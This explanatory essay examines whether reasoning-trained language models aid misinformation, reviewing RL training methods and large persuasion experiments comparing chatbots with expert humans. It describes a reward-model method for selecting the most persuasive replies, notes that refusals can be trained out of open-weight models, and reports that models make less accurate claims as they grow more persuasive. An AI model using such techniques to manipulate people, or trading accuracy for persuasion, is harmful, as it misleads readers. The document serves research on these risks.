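# Misuse of Better-Reasoning Language Models for Misinformation and Manipulation, and the Case for Pairing Capability Gains with Safety Evaluation

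## The claim that better reasoning makes language models easier to misuse

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Since 2024 the leading developers have trained their models this way because it makes them much better at mathematics, programming and science. When reporting results, researchers who work on this training often warn that the ability that helps a model solve hard problems may also help people spread falsehoods or manipulate others. Most who give this warning also recommend that whoever deploys the improved model test it and put safeguards around it.

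Two papers from 2026 are typical. In May, Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues proposed a more stable way to train a model on answers produced by an older version of it (*Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic*). They write in an appendix that better reasoning systems can support education and science but "may also improve the effectiveness of systems used for misinformation", and they ask for safeguards, evaluation and monitoring alongside methods like theirs. In October, Phan, Hegde and colleagues described a method that gives a model hints on problems it cannot yet solve (*Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization*). They call stronger reasoning "inherently dual-use", meaning that it serves both good and harmful ends, and list automated persuasion and misinformation among the harmful ones.

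Other papers identify different dangers. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* (2026) warns that models that look up documents while they reason could assist misinformation campaigns. *Probing to Refine* (2026), on passing reasoning skill from a large model to a small one, mentions automated misinformation from compact models, which makes cost as much of an issue as quality. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training* (2025) raises the prospect of "more efficient or persuasive systems for disinformation". *Beyond Entropy* (2026) is the vaguest about the danger, mentioning only undesirable activities, but it proposes fairly concrete remedies: safety evaluations, misuse monitoring and access controls.

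These are predictions, and the two teams quoted at length did not test whether their models had become better at writing propaganda. Sakhi and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics problems, and Phan and colleagues used mathematics, science and picture-based questions. Such statements are also partly a formality, because the NeurIPS conference asks for one on a checklist. *Chain of Execution Supervision Promotes General Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) has only "NA" for that item. The number of papers that repeat the warning is therefore poor evidence that it is true.

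The remedies Phan and colleagues propose deserve the same caution. Most of them, such as careful design of the answer checker, audits of the training data and tests on unfamiliar problems, would mainly help a model answer correctly more often. Only the last, deployment safeguards for high-capability models, directly addresses users who mean harm.

### Earlier forms of the warning

The warning predates reasoning training. When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, its researchers argued that the potential for misuse grows with the quality of the text a model can write, because misinformation, spam and phishing had until then depended on people who wrote well enough. After the release of the previous model, GPT-2, they had monitored online forums and found plenty of discussion of misuse but no successful deployments. One obstacle was unreliability, since a disinformation bot that produces nonsense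 one time in a hundred still needs a person to check its output.

In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. The company's researchers now had a different reason to worry about misuse, since a model that is better at doing what its users intend is also better at helping those who intend to mislead.

The suspected cause has thus shifted from writing fluently to following instructions, and then to reasoning. Current models can already do the first two, so the latest warning is new only if it is about what reasoning adds to them.

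### How models learn to reason

Reasoning training is part of post-training, which developers do after a model has learned to predict text. The main method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer collects problems with known answers and has the model attempt each one several times. In each attempt, the model writes intermediate steps, known as thinking content, and then a final answer. An automatic checker scores that answer against the known one, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

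Phan and colleagues give the example of a problem with five Earth-like planets, which take two units of colonisation each, and six Mars-like planets, which take one each. The task is to count the combinations of planets that humanity can occupy using exactly twelve units. One attempt set up the right equation but included ten combinations that would need eight Mars-like planets, so it arrived at 110 and scored 0 for accuracy. A second attempt, made with a hint, arrived at 100 and scored 1.

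Over many problems, training searches for the parameters θ that make the following quantity as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

This is the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. x is a problem from the training set D, y is the model's whole response, and r is the score. π_θ is the set of probabilities that the model under training gives to possible responses, and π_ref is the same for the starting model. The KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are the same, while β sets the weight of the penalty.

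Teams use the penalty differently. In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) measure drift from a frozen copy of the starting model. Sakhi and colleagues measure it from the more recent version that generated the training answers. Phan and colleagues follow other recent work in setting β to zero, which lets the model explore more freely but leaves no term in the objective to preserve its earlier habits, including refusing harmful requests.

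Training usually scores each attempt relative to the others. In a widely used algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training program subtracts the average score of all attempts at a problem from each attempt's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the scores. Suppose that one of four attempts at the planet problem gives the right answer, 100, and the other three give 110. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all four are wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, which the hints are meant to prevent.

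For some time the method worked mainly in mathematics and code, as *RLPR* (2025) notes, because simple rules can check answers there. In other subjects, such rules can reject correct answers. For example, a rule that expects "4.9 J" marks "4.9 N·m" as wrong, although the two are the same quantity in a question about work. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) give this example in *General-Reasoner*, which extended the training to physics, chemistry, finance, the social sciences and the humanities. From about five million web items, they kept some 230,000 questions with short, checkable answers, dropping those that another model always or never solved in eight tries. They also trained a small model to score answers by judging whether two answers mean the same thing. The training raised one four-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many subjects, from 51.6 to 62.8 per cent.

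A different solution needs no checker. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) and *RLPR* both give the model a higher reward the more probability it assigns to the known answer after its reasoning. Piao and Park refine the idea by giving more credit to the parts of the reasoning that fit the answer. Their method averaged 37.0 per cent on four general tests, against 34.6 for ordinary right-or-wrong scoring and 31.2 before any training.

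All this has widened the range of subjects, but each question still needs a reference answer. A task like writing a leaflet to frighten parents has no reference answer, and none of these rewards depends on whether a reader changes their mind. The dual-use claim therefore assumes that skill at solving problems transfers to persuading people.

Gains from training do not always transfer even from one test to another. Ma and colleagues note that the earlier s1 models improved greatly in mathematics but lost 4 to 6 per cent on MMLU-Pro. When Phan and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics alone, ordinary GRPO raised its mathematics average from 16.1 to 19.7 but left its average on three broader tests at 28.3. Their own method raised the two averages to 26.8 and 32.2. Training on mathematics can therefore bring broader gains, though not with every method, and persuasion is much less like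 mathematics than a science quiz is.

### Persuasion, manipulation and misuse

Misinformation is any false or misleading content, whatever its author believes. Disinformation is the part that people spread with intent to deceive. If someone asks a model for a social-media campaign that calls a safe vaccine deadly, the posts are misinformation. They are also disinformation if she knows the vaccine is safe, but not if she believes it is deadly. Her request may be identical in both cases, so a developer cannot always tell them apart by reading it.

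Persuasion is broader and covers any communication intended to change what someone believes or does. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish two forms. A model's output is rationally persuasive if it is likely to convince people with relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. It is manipulative if it is likely to convince them by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in a way that tends to degrade their ability to decide for themselves. Deception, which instils a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. Philosophers often require a manipulator to act intentionally, but these definitions do not, so they apply to a model's text whether or not a model can intend anything.

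In the vaccine campaign, a post that accurately reports a documented side effect and how rare it is would count as rational persuasion. A post telling mothers that no loving parent would take the risk is manipulative even if it contains no false statement of fact, because it works through guilt. A post citing a clinical trial that never took place is deceptive.

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, citing a fitness coach who describes proven health benefits but also shames the client about his body. They add that rational persuasion can cause harm when the listener lacks an important fact. For example, good arguments might lead someone to serve a child a nutritious meal without knowing that the child is allergic to it. Likewise, a parent who learns the true rate of a vaccine side effect, but not how dangerous the disease is, may leave a child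 unprotected. This matters for the dual-use claim because reasoning training, if it improves persuasion at all, would probably do so by helping a model find and order its arguments. A filter that looks for emotional tricks could miss text that persuades this way.

Misuse, finally, is harm that a person causes by deliberately using a model for a harmful purpose. The campaign is misuse if its author sets out to deceive people. If a worried parent asks about side effects and the model gives a wrong figure, that is an honest error instead. If a health agency asks for a neutral leaflet and the model slants it against the vaccine, in pursuit of an aim that nobody gave it, that is a failure of alignment rather than misuse, in the sense used by *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov et al., 2024). The paper calls a system aligned when it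 is trying to behave as its developer intends. Its definition of safety covers unplanned harm and expressly excludes intentional harm, so a model could satisfy that definition and still be an excellent tool for a propagandist.

Better reasoning may reduce errors while increasing misuse. *When to Retrieve During Reasoning* says that greater accuracy means fewer invented facts for ordinary users and possibly more help for malicious ones. A lower error rate therefore does not address the warning about misuse.

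### Four links that need separate evidence

Several things must be true for better reasoning to lead to more harm and for the proposed remedy to work. Researchers can test each one separately.

1. Gains in reasoning make a model more persuasive. To find out, one has to compare the effect on real readers of models that differ in reasoning and in as little else as possible. Scores in mathematics cannot settle it.
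2. The model complies. Here the evidence comes from sending it requests like the one for the vaccine campaign, in blunt and in disguised wording, and counting how often it writes what the user wants.
3. The output reaches people and moves them. Participants in an experiment are paid to read, while a campaign has to win attention from an audience that can scroll past it, so this needs evidence from ordinary life.
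4. Evaluation and safety training reduce the harm. An evaluation on its own only measures. It reduces harm if someone acts on the result, by retraining the model, restricting access or delaying its release.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates propensity, how often a model uses manipulative techniques, from efficacy, how far people's beliefs or actions change. It found that propensity does not consistently predict efficacy, so measuring one cannot replace measuring the other. It similarly distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs even when manipulation fails, because the attempt wrongs its target by undermining their capacity to deliberate. Outcome harm occurs only if the manipulation succeeds and the resulting change is bad for the person.

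Invented numbers can illustrate how the links combine. Suppose an older model changes the minds of two readers in a hundred and writes every campaign anyone requests. Its successor reasons better and changes four minds in a hundred, but refuses nine requests in ten. Given the same requests and audience, the successor changes a fifth as many minds, even though it is twice as persuasive. That reduction disappears if a determined user can rephrase the request until the model complies, or can switch to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain to stop refusing. If the posts reach only people who already oppose the vaccine, neither model changes much.

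## What makes a chatbot persuasive

Most of the evidence on what makes chatbots persuasive comes from online experiments in which a model tries to change a paid participant's mind. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these. Its three studies covered 19 models and 707 political issues and had 76,977 participants, or 42,357 if people who took part more than once are counted only once. In 2026 several of the same researchers set newer models against champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Both projects suggest that chatbots change attitudes mainly by supplying many factual claims very quickly, but it is less clear how much the quality of the arguments matters.

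### How the experiments work

The 2025 studies all followed the same steps.

1. A British adult signs up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and receives a political issue at random.
2. The participant rates their agreement with a position on that issue on three scales from 0 to 100, then explains their view in writing.
3. Software assigns them at random to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, they talk to a model that has instructions to win them over to the position. In the control group there is no persuasive conversation, and most participants chat with a model about something non-political.
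4. The conversation lasts between two and ten rounds of messages. Participants could leave after two rounds without losing their fee, but on average they stayed for seven rounds and nine minutes.
5. The participant rates the same position again.

The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings at the end, after a statistical adjustment for where each person started:

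$$\text{effect}=\bar{Y}_{\text{treatment}}-\bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

Suppose both groups start at an average of 55, and the treatment group ends at 66 and the control group at 57. The effect is 9 percentage points (pp) rather than 11, because people who heard no arguments also moved by 2. This is an average movement along the scale, which could come from many small shifts or a few large ones, so it does not mean that nine people in a hundred changed sides.

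Talking to a model changed people's views more than reading a 200-word message written by the same model, by 2.9 pp for GPT-4o and 3.6 pp for GPT-4.5. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again a month later, the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o had fallen from 8.80 to 3.17 pp, so about 36 per cent of it remained. In a second round of conversations on a wider range of issues, 42 per cent remained. The effect of the written message faded more slowly, from 6.05 to 3.00 pp, so after a month the advantage of conversation had almost disappeared.

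### Size, persuasion training and personal data

A natural guess is that models become more persuasive as they grow. To check, the researchers compared 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. They measured size by compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model's initial training. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, moved attitudes by only 1.2 pp, while one with 405 billion parameters managed 8.7 pp. Across all the models, each tenfold increase in compute went with an extra 1.59 pp (95 per cent interval 1.07 to 2.13). For two models with compute C₁ and C₂, the predicted difference in effect is therefore

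$$\Delta=1.59\times\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{C_2}{C_1}\right)$$

The formula predicts that a model with a hundred times the compute of the largest then available would be about 3.2 pp more persuasive. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 pp more persuasive than its August 2024 version, though the two are thought to be the same size and to differ only in post-training. A routine update thus made more difference than the formula predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. By outside estimates, xAI's Grok-3 used about twelve times as much compute as GPT-4o, but its effect was 9.05 pp, compared with 11.76 pp for the March version of GPT-4o.

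The formula is least reliable for the most advanced models. Among models that commercial developers had post-trained in their own ways, the gain per tenfold increase was only 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, so there may be no gain. The gain was clearer, at 1.83 pp, among open-weight models that the researchers had given identical training in conversation. No one outside OpenAI knows what changed between the two versions of GPT-4o. Post-training includes reasoning training, but also training in tone, length and willingness to commit to a claim, so the 3.50 pp difference between them shows that post-training matters, but not which part of it.

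The team also tried training for persuasion directly, with a reward based on changes of mind instead of correct answers. They took 56,283 persuasive conversations for which they knew how far the participant had moved, and used them to train a copy of GPT-4o to predict that movement from the conversation so far. This copy is called a reward model. At every turn, the chatbot then drafted at least 12 possible replies (20 in the third study), the reward model scored each one, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score. In symbols, with h for the conversation so far, y₁ to y_k for the drafts and r for the predicted persuasive effect,

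$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y_i\in\{y_1,\dots,y_k\}} r(h,y_i)$$

The chatbot's own parameters stay as they were. The gain comes entirely from discarding its weaker drafts.

The reward model added 2.32 pp to a baseline of 7.3 pp on open-weight models. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, matching the August version of GPT-4o. A simpler method, training the models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful earlier conversations, added a negligible 0.26 pp. Commercial models gained only 0.63 pp on average from the reward model, perhaps because their drafts were similar and there was less to choose from.

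Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive systems and avoid the safeguards on commercial models. Their result supports this only in part, because the small model wrote the replies but a specially trained GPT-4o chose each one. The training data for GPT-4o came from tens of thousands of paid conversations. Someone working alone would need substitutes for both that model and its training data.

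Personal data made much less difference than public debate about "microtargeting" would suggest. The researchers gave some models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in the later studies also details such as age, education, party and ideology. They put this information in the model's instructions, trained the model on it, or gave it to the reward model. The average gain was 0.43 pp on a baseline of 8.5, and no method added as much as 1 pp. The samples were large enough that this small effect is almost certainly real.

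*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found something similar in a different setting. Its 407 participants decided whether to approve a budget that experts had recommended, before and after an assistant argued against it. Every assistant used the same counterarguments, but some had a warm tone, some tailored their explanations to the user's context, and some did both. The neutral assistant, which did neither, was the most persuasive. Warmth and tailoring each reduced the effect, but combining them restored it. With about a hundred people in each group, that last pattern could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that an assistant can persuade without warmth or tailoring.

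### The information-density explanation

Each model in the 2025 studies also received one of eight sets of instructions. The basic instruction was only to be as persuasive as possible. Others described techniques from research on persuasion, such as telling stories, appealing to the participant's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views and listens. The instruction to present plenty of facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.60 pp, compared with 8.34 pp for the basic instruction. Moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic instruction, by 0.8 and 1.5 pp respectively. These techniques may still work when people use them, since listeners may find a machine's empathy less convincing than a person's.

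To see why, the researchers measured information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a model makes in a conversation. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more attitude change. The correlation was 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 percentage points more attitude change. The interval around the correlation is very wide, from 0.09 to 0.99, because the researchers compared only eight sets of instructions. Other results supported the link, however. The reward model was trained only to predict attitude change, but the replies it picked for the open-weight models contained 1.15 more claims per conversation. Information density accounted for 44 per cent of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75 per cent among commercial models. The pattern also held when the researchers used participants' ratings of how much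 they had learned instead of the number of claims.

The third study supports this explanation but also shows its limits. In each cell below, the first figure is for the other seven prompts and the second is for the information prompt.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Share of claims accurate | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90% → 84% | 8.5 → 10.4 pp |
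| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78% → 62% | 11.8 → 15.4 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82% → 72% | 10.5 → 15.5 pp |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73% → 45% | 9.0 → 11.8 pp |

Every model made more claims under the information prompt and persuaded people more. But Grok-3 made the most claims and was much less persuasive than GPT-4.5. At 0.30 percentage points per claim, its 22 extra claims should have added almost 7 points, but they added less than 3. The number of claims predicts quite well which instructions will work best for a given model, but it predicts less well which model will be most persuasive.

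Newer models may make more claims per message by default. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reused the persuasion prompt and 60 of the issues with a more recent model and counted 2.01 claims per message, against 0.70 in the 2025 studies. The newer model may explain the difference, but the two projects differed in other ways too, and nobody has tested the two models side by side.

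### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

The table also shows the loss of accuracy that came with the extra claims. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of it with web search then scored each one for accuracy from 0 to 100. In a check on 198 messages, these scores correlated at 0.84 with the average ratings of two professional fact-checkers. Of all the claims, 81 per cent scored above 50, the threshold for counting as accurate.

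What made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Under the information prompt, accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent for the March version of GPT-4o. In the second study, it fell from 70 to 56 per cent for GPT-4.5, so nearly half of that model's claims were wrong. The post-training that made the later GPT-4o 3.50 pp more persuasive was accompanied by a 12.5 pp fall in accuracy. The reward model lowered the accuracy of open-weight models by 2.2 pp. Imitating successful conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 pp and left persuasiveness about the same.

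Model size does not explain this. Among the open-weight models given the same conversation training, the larger ones were more accurate. But in the second study, GPT-4.5's share of inaccurate claims was about 13 percentage points higher than that of GPT-3.5, a much smaller model released more than two years earlier.

Falsehoods do not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the 405-billion-parameter Llama model to use made-up information, it was no more persuasive than under the ordinary information prompt, and if anything slightly less (−0.73 pp, a difference that could be chance). Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not add to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy more likely arises because a model pushed to produce many claims runs out of well-supported ones. The fabrication test was weak, though.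 The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 pp, so the result does not show how persuasive a thoroughly dishonest model could be.

The researchers also estimated how persuasive a chatbot could be if someone combined the most effective model, instructions, training and personal data. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive. The measured effect in these conversations was 15.9 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for the average conversation, and it was 26.1 pp among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30 per cent were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16 per cent overall. A propagandist who chooses the most persuasive model available may therefore spread many false claims without ever asking for one.

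### Models against expert persuaders

A model that moves attitudes by 10 pp may still be less persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments with 18,978 conversations. The design was the same as before, except that participants talked to either a model or a person and did not know which. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all of them used the information prompt when trying to change attitudes.

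The best human persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000. One group was roughly the top tenth of 1,154 crowd workers who had competed in a three-week persuasion tournament. Another was 56 debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues by vote and spent about eight paid hours researching them.

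| Persuaders | Number | Their effect | Lead of the AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

None of the 318 estimates for individual crowd workers and debaters was higher than the models' average. Among participants who had opposed the position at the start, 48 per cent of those who talked to a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person, depending on which group that person belonged to.

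For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with the model that had outperformed them. They could practise against it, see how far each of their conversations had moved the participant, and look up what the model would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54 per cent more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 pp was too small to distinguish from chance.

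The researchers then handicapped the model instead. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. A model produced 294 words in less than a second. In a new condition, the software delayed the model's replies by about 92 seconds and told it to write about as much as a debater would. Models follow such instructions only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day:

$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar{E}-p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1-p_t}$$

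Here ℓ_t is the length they asked for on day t, Ē is the debaters' average length, M̄_t is the model's average so far, and p_t is the share of conversations already finished. If the debaters average 51 words and the model has averaged 59 over the first half of its conversations, the target is (51 − 0.5 × 59) / 0.5 = 43 words, which brings the final average back to 51.

Under these limits, the model's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 to 0.0 percentage points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations lasted as many rounds as before, so people getting bored and leaving early can't explain the drop.

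The advantage also shrank with time. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants in the attitude studies again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who replied, one conversation with a model still had a small effect, down from 12.9 to 1.9 pp. The human persuaders' effect had dropped from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Actions do not follow the same pattern

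People who spread misinformation usually want to change what others do as well as what they believe, and the explanation works less well for actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions, with their names and email addresses, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 percentage points in the second.

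The information prompt was again among the best at changing attitudes to the petition, but in the second study it was the worst of eight strategies at getting signatures. Its effect on signing was 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for the best strategy, a mixture of all the techniques. Conversations from which people said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (a correlation of 0.87), but how much people said they had learned had no detectable relation to signing (−0.15). Attitudes shifted mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

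These correlations come from only 15 conditions in one study and eight in the other, so they cannot rule out a modest link between changing minds and prompting action. Still, they suggest that the two tasks differ. Convincing a parent that a safe vaccine is dangerous may require many plausible claims, while getting a parent who already believes it to sign a petition may depend more on asking at the right moment and suggesting a next step.

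Models can outperform professionals at the second task too. In the last of the experiments with expert persuaders, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The model's instructions called for concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information may have contributed to the result, but this experiment had no condition in which the model wrote at human speed. About four and a half months later, participants had another £1 to divide, and neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

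### Volume or quality

Three findings support the view that models are better at changing attitudes because they make more claims. Slowing and shortening the models' replies cut the number of claims per conversation from about 37 to 12 and eliminated their advantage. The change also lowered participants' ratings of argument strength and of their own learning by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood. Across 13 groups of people and models, the logarithm of the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues could no longer detect an advantage for the models.

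However, the experiment limited speed and length together, so it cannot show which of them mattered. A slower message gives the reader more time to think of a reply. A shorter one has room for fewer claims, less explanation of each, and fewer answers to objections, so the drop in the ratings for strength of argument could reflect weaker arguments as well as fewer of them.

Persuasiveness seems to depend on more than the number of claims. Coaching increased the number of claims the debaters made per conversation by 1.6, or 54 per cent, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted model made about 12 and was no more persuasive. Each of the debaters' claims therefore seems to have been more effective, perhaps because they chose them better, explained them better or sounded more like a person.

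Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their data fit several explanations of why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little. A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. Or readers may take the list's length as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the items on it. If readers respond only to length, better reasoning adds nothing to what a fast and fluent model can already do. But if persuasion depends mostly on one good argument, a model that is better at finding it would need fewer attempts.

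Some evidence suggests that people respond to the amount of information more than its accuracy. Participants were almost no more likely to feel that their partner had "lied or made things up" when more of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and false claims contributed as much as true ones to their sense of having learned a lot. But people's own accounts of what changed their minds suggest that content matters too. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined conversations in which a model argued against participants' conspiracy beliefs. The 584 people whose belief had weakened overwhelmingly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own reasons. Many of the 474 whose belief had not weakened complained of too little depth or evidence. People are not always right about what persuaded them, and a model sorted their answers into categories, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.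 It does suggest one way to reconcile the findings on personalisation, since a chatbot can respond to what someone has just written without knowing their age or how they vote.

None of these experiments kept the number of claims fixed while varying how well the model reasoned with them. Comparisons of the same model with thinking switched on and off come closer.

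## How much reasoning ability adds to persuasion and manipulation

Thinking before replying could make a model more persuasive in several ways, and each would show up differently in an experiment.

| What thinking could improve | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Finding stronger arguments | Replies written after thinking change more minds than replies of the same length, with as many claims, written without it |
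| Anticipating objections | Thinking helps more with listeners who argue back than with people who only read a message |
| Modelling the listener | The model does almost as well when it has to find out what the listener knows and wants as when it has that information from the start |
| Planning over many turns | The benefit grows as the conversation goes on, and early questions prepare later arguments |
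| Keeping a false story consistent | The model contradicts itself less under questioning, and listeners go on believing it |

Stronger arguments would help honest advocates as much as propagandists, but a consistent false story helps only people who want to deceive. No published study seems to test all five. Most studies compare models that differ in many ways besides reasoning, or measure persuasion on other models instead of people.

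### General capability and political persuasion

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive about politics. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants and covered seven leading models. Each participant considered one of two US policies, either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their own residents. Some talked to a model, typically for seven turns, while a placebo group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. The researchers then compared the share of each group that took the side the model had argued for.

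In the first experiment, in August 2025, a conversation about immigration raised that share by 0.203 on average, or about 20 people in every hundred, while a campaign video raised it by 0.135. On the minimum wage, the models' effect was 0.136, compared with an estimated 0.059 for a video. The video estimate comes from an earlier study because a technical fault left the new study's video blank. The immigration video lasted 43 seconds, while a conversation could last more than eight minutes. The results therefore show that a chatbot can be more persuasive than a typical advertisement, which is easier than out-arguing a person who has the same amount of time.

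The second experiment, in November 2025, used three newer models alongside Grok 4. Half the conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and half used the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues.

| Model | Average effect | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.187 | 0.174 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5 | 0.156 | 0.204 | 0.110 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.147 | 0.159 | 0.136 |
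| Grok 4 | 0.118 | 0.104 | 0.137 |

Claude models had the largest average effect in both experiments. Grok 4 had the smallest, except on the minimum wage in August, when GPT-4.1's effect was slightly smaller.

This ranking does not fit well with the idea that reasoning drives persuasion. Grok 4 came last, although xAI reported at its release that it scored 50.7 per cent on Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test across many subjects. That was about twice what OpenAI's o3 had scored three months earlier. In August, Grok 4 was about level with GPT-4.1, which has no thinking stage. The prompt also mattered more than the choice of model. Switching GPT-5 from the plain prompt to the information prompt cut its effect by 0.094, more than the gap of 0.069 between Claude and Grok, without changing how well GPT-5 can reason.

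The change between the two experiments gives some support to the conclusion. Grok 4 was in both, so it can serve as a rough baseline. On the minimum wage in August, Claude Sonnet 4 was ahead of Grok 4 by 0.032 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.014, while GPT-4.1 was behind it by 0.010. In November their successors were ahead by 0.060, 0.029 and 0.038 respectively, so all three companies' models had gained on it. But each of these gaps has a standard error of up to about 0.02, and the design had also changed. In August every model argued against the higher minimum wage, whatever the participant thought, whereas in November each model always argued against the participant's own view.

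Even if the gains are real, they could come from other parts of post-training, as with the two versions of GPT-4o. Chen, Kalla and Le varied the model and the prompt, but not how much a given model reasoned, so their data fit the claim that newer models persuade better but cannot show that reasoning is the cause.

The researchers also had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 of the conversations for ten persuasion strategies, each on a scale from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with how far each participant had moved on a five-point attitude scale. Each additional point for calls to action, such as a suggestion to write to a representative, was associated with 0.379 more movement. An additional point for rebutting the participant was associated with 0.334 less, and a point for sources and numbers had no detectable association (0.007). The participants' reactions may well have influenced which strategies the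 model used, rather than the reverse. A model has more reason to suggest writing to a representative once someone is starting to agree, and more reason to rebut someone who resists. If the strategies did cause the differences in movement, the results would count against the theory that better arguments are more persuasive.

### Transfer from checkable tasks

A fairer comparison would keep the developer the same and vary the reasoning ability. OpenAI came close to this in 2024 with o1, its first family of reasoning models. o1 did much better than the older GPT-4o on tasks with checkable answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that in programming contests, GPT-4o ranked in the 11th percentile of human competitors and o1 in the 89th.

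The o1 models' better reasoning did not make them clearly more persuasive than GPT-4o. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) describes a test in which people saw two short political posts, written by different models from the same prompt and for the same side, and picked the more persuasive one. o1 won 47.1 per cent of its comparisons with GPT-4o, and the smaller o1-mini and the earlier o1-preview were no clear improvement either. In another test, human raters scored replies to posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Replies from GPT-4o and all the o1 models beat a randomly chosen human reply about 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

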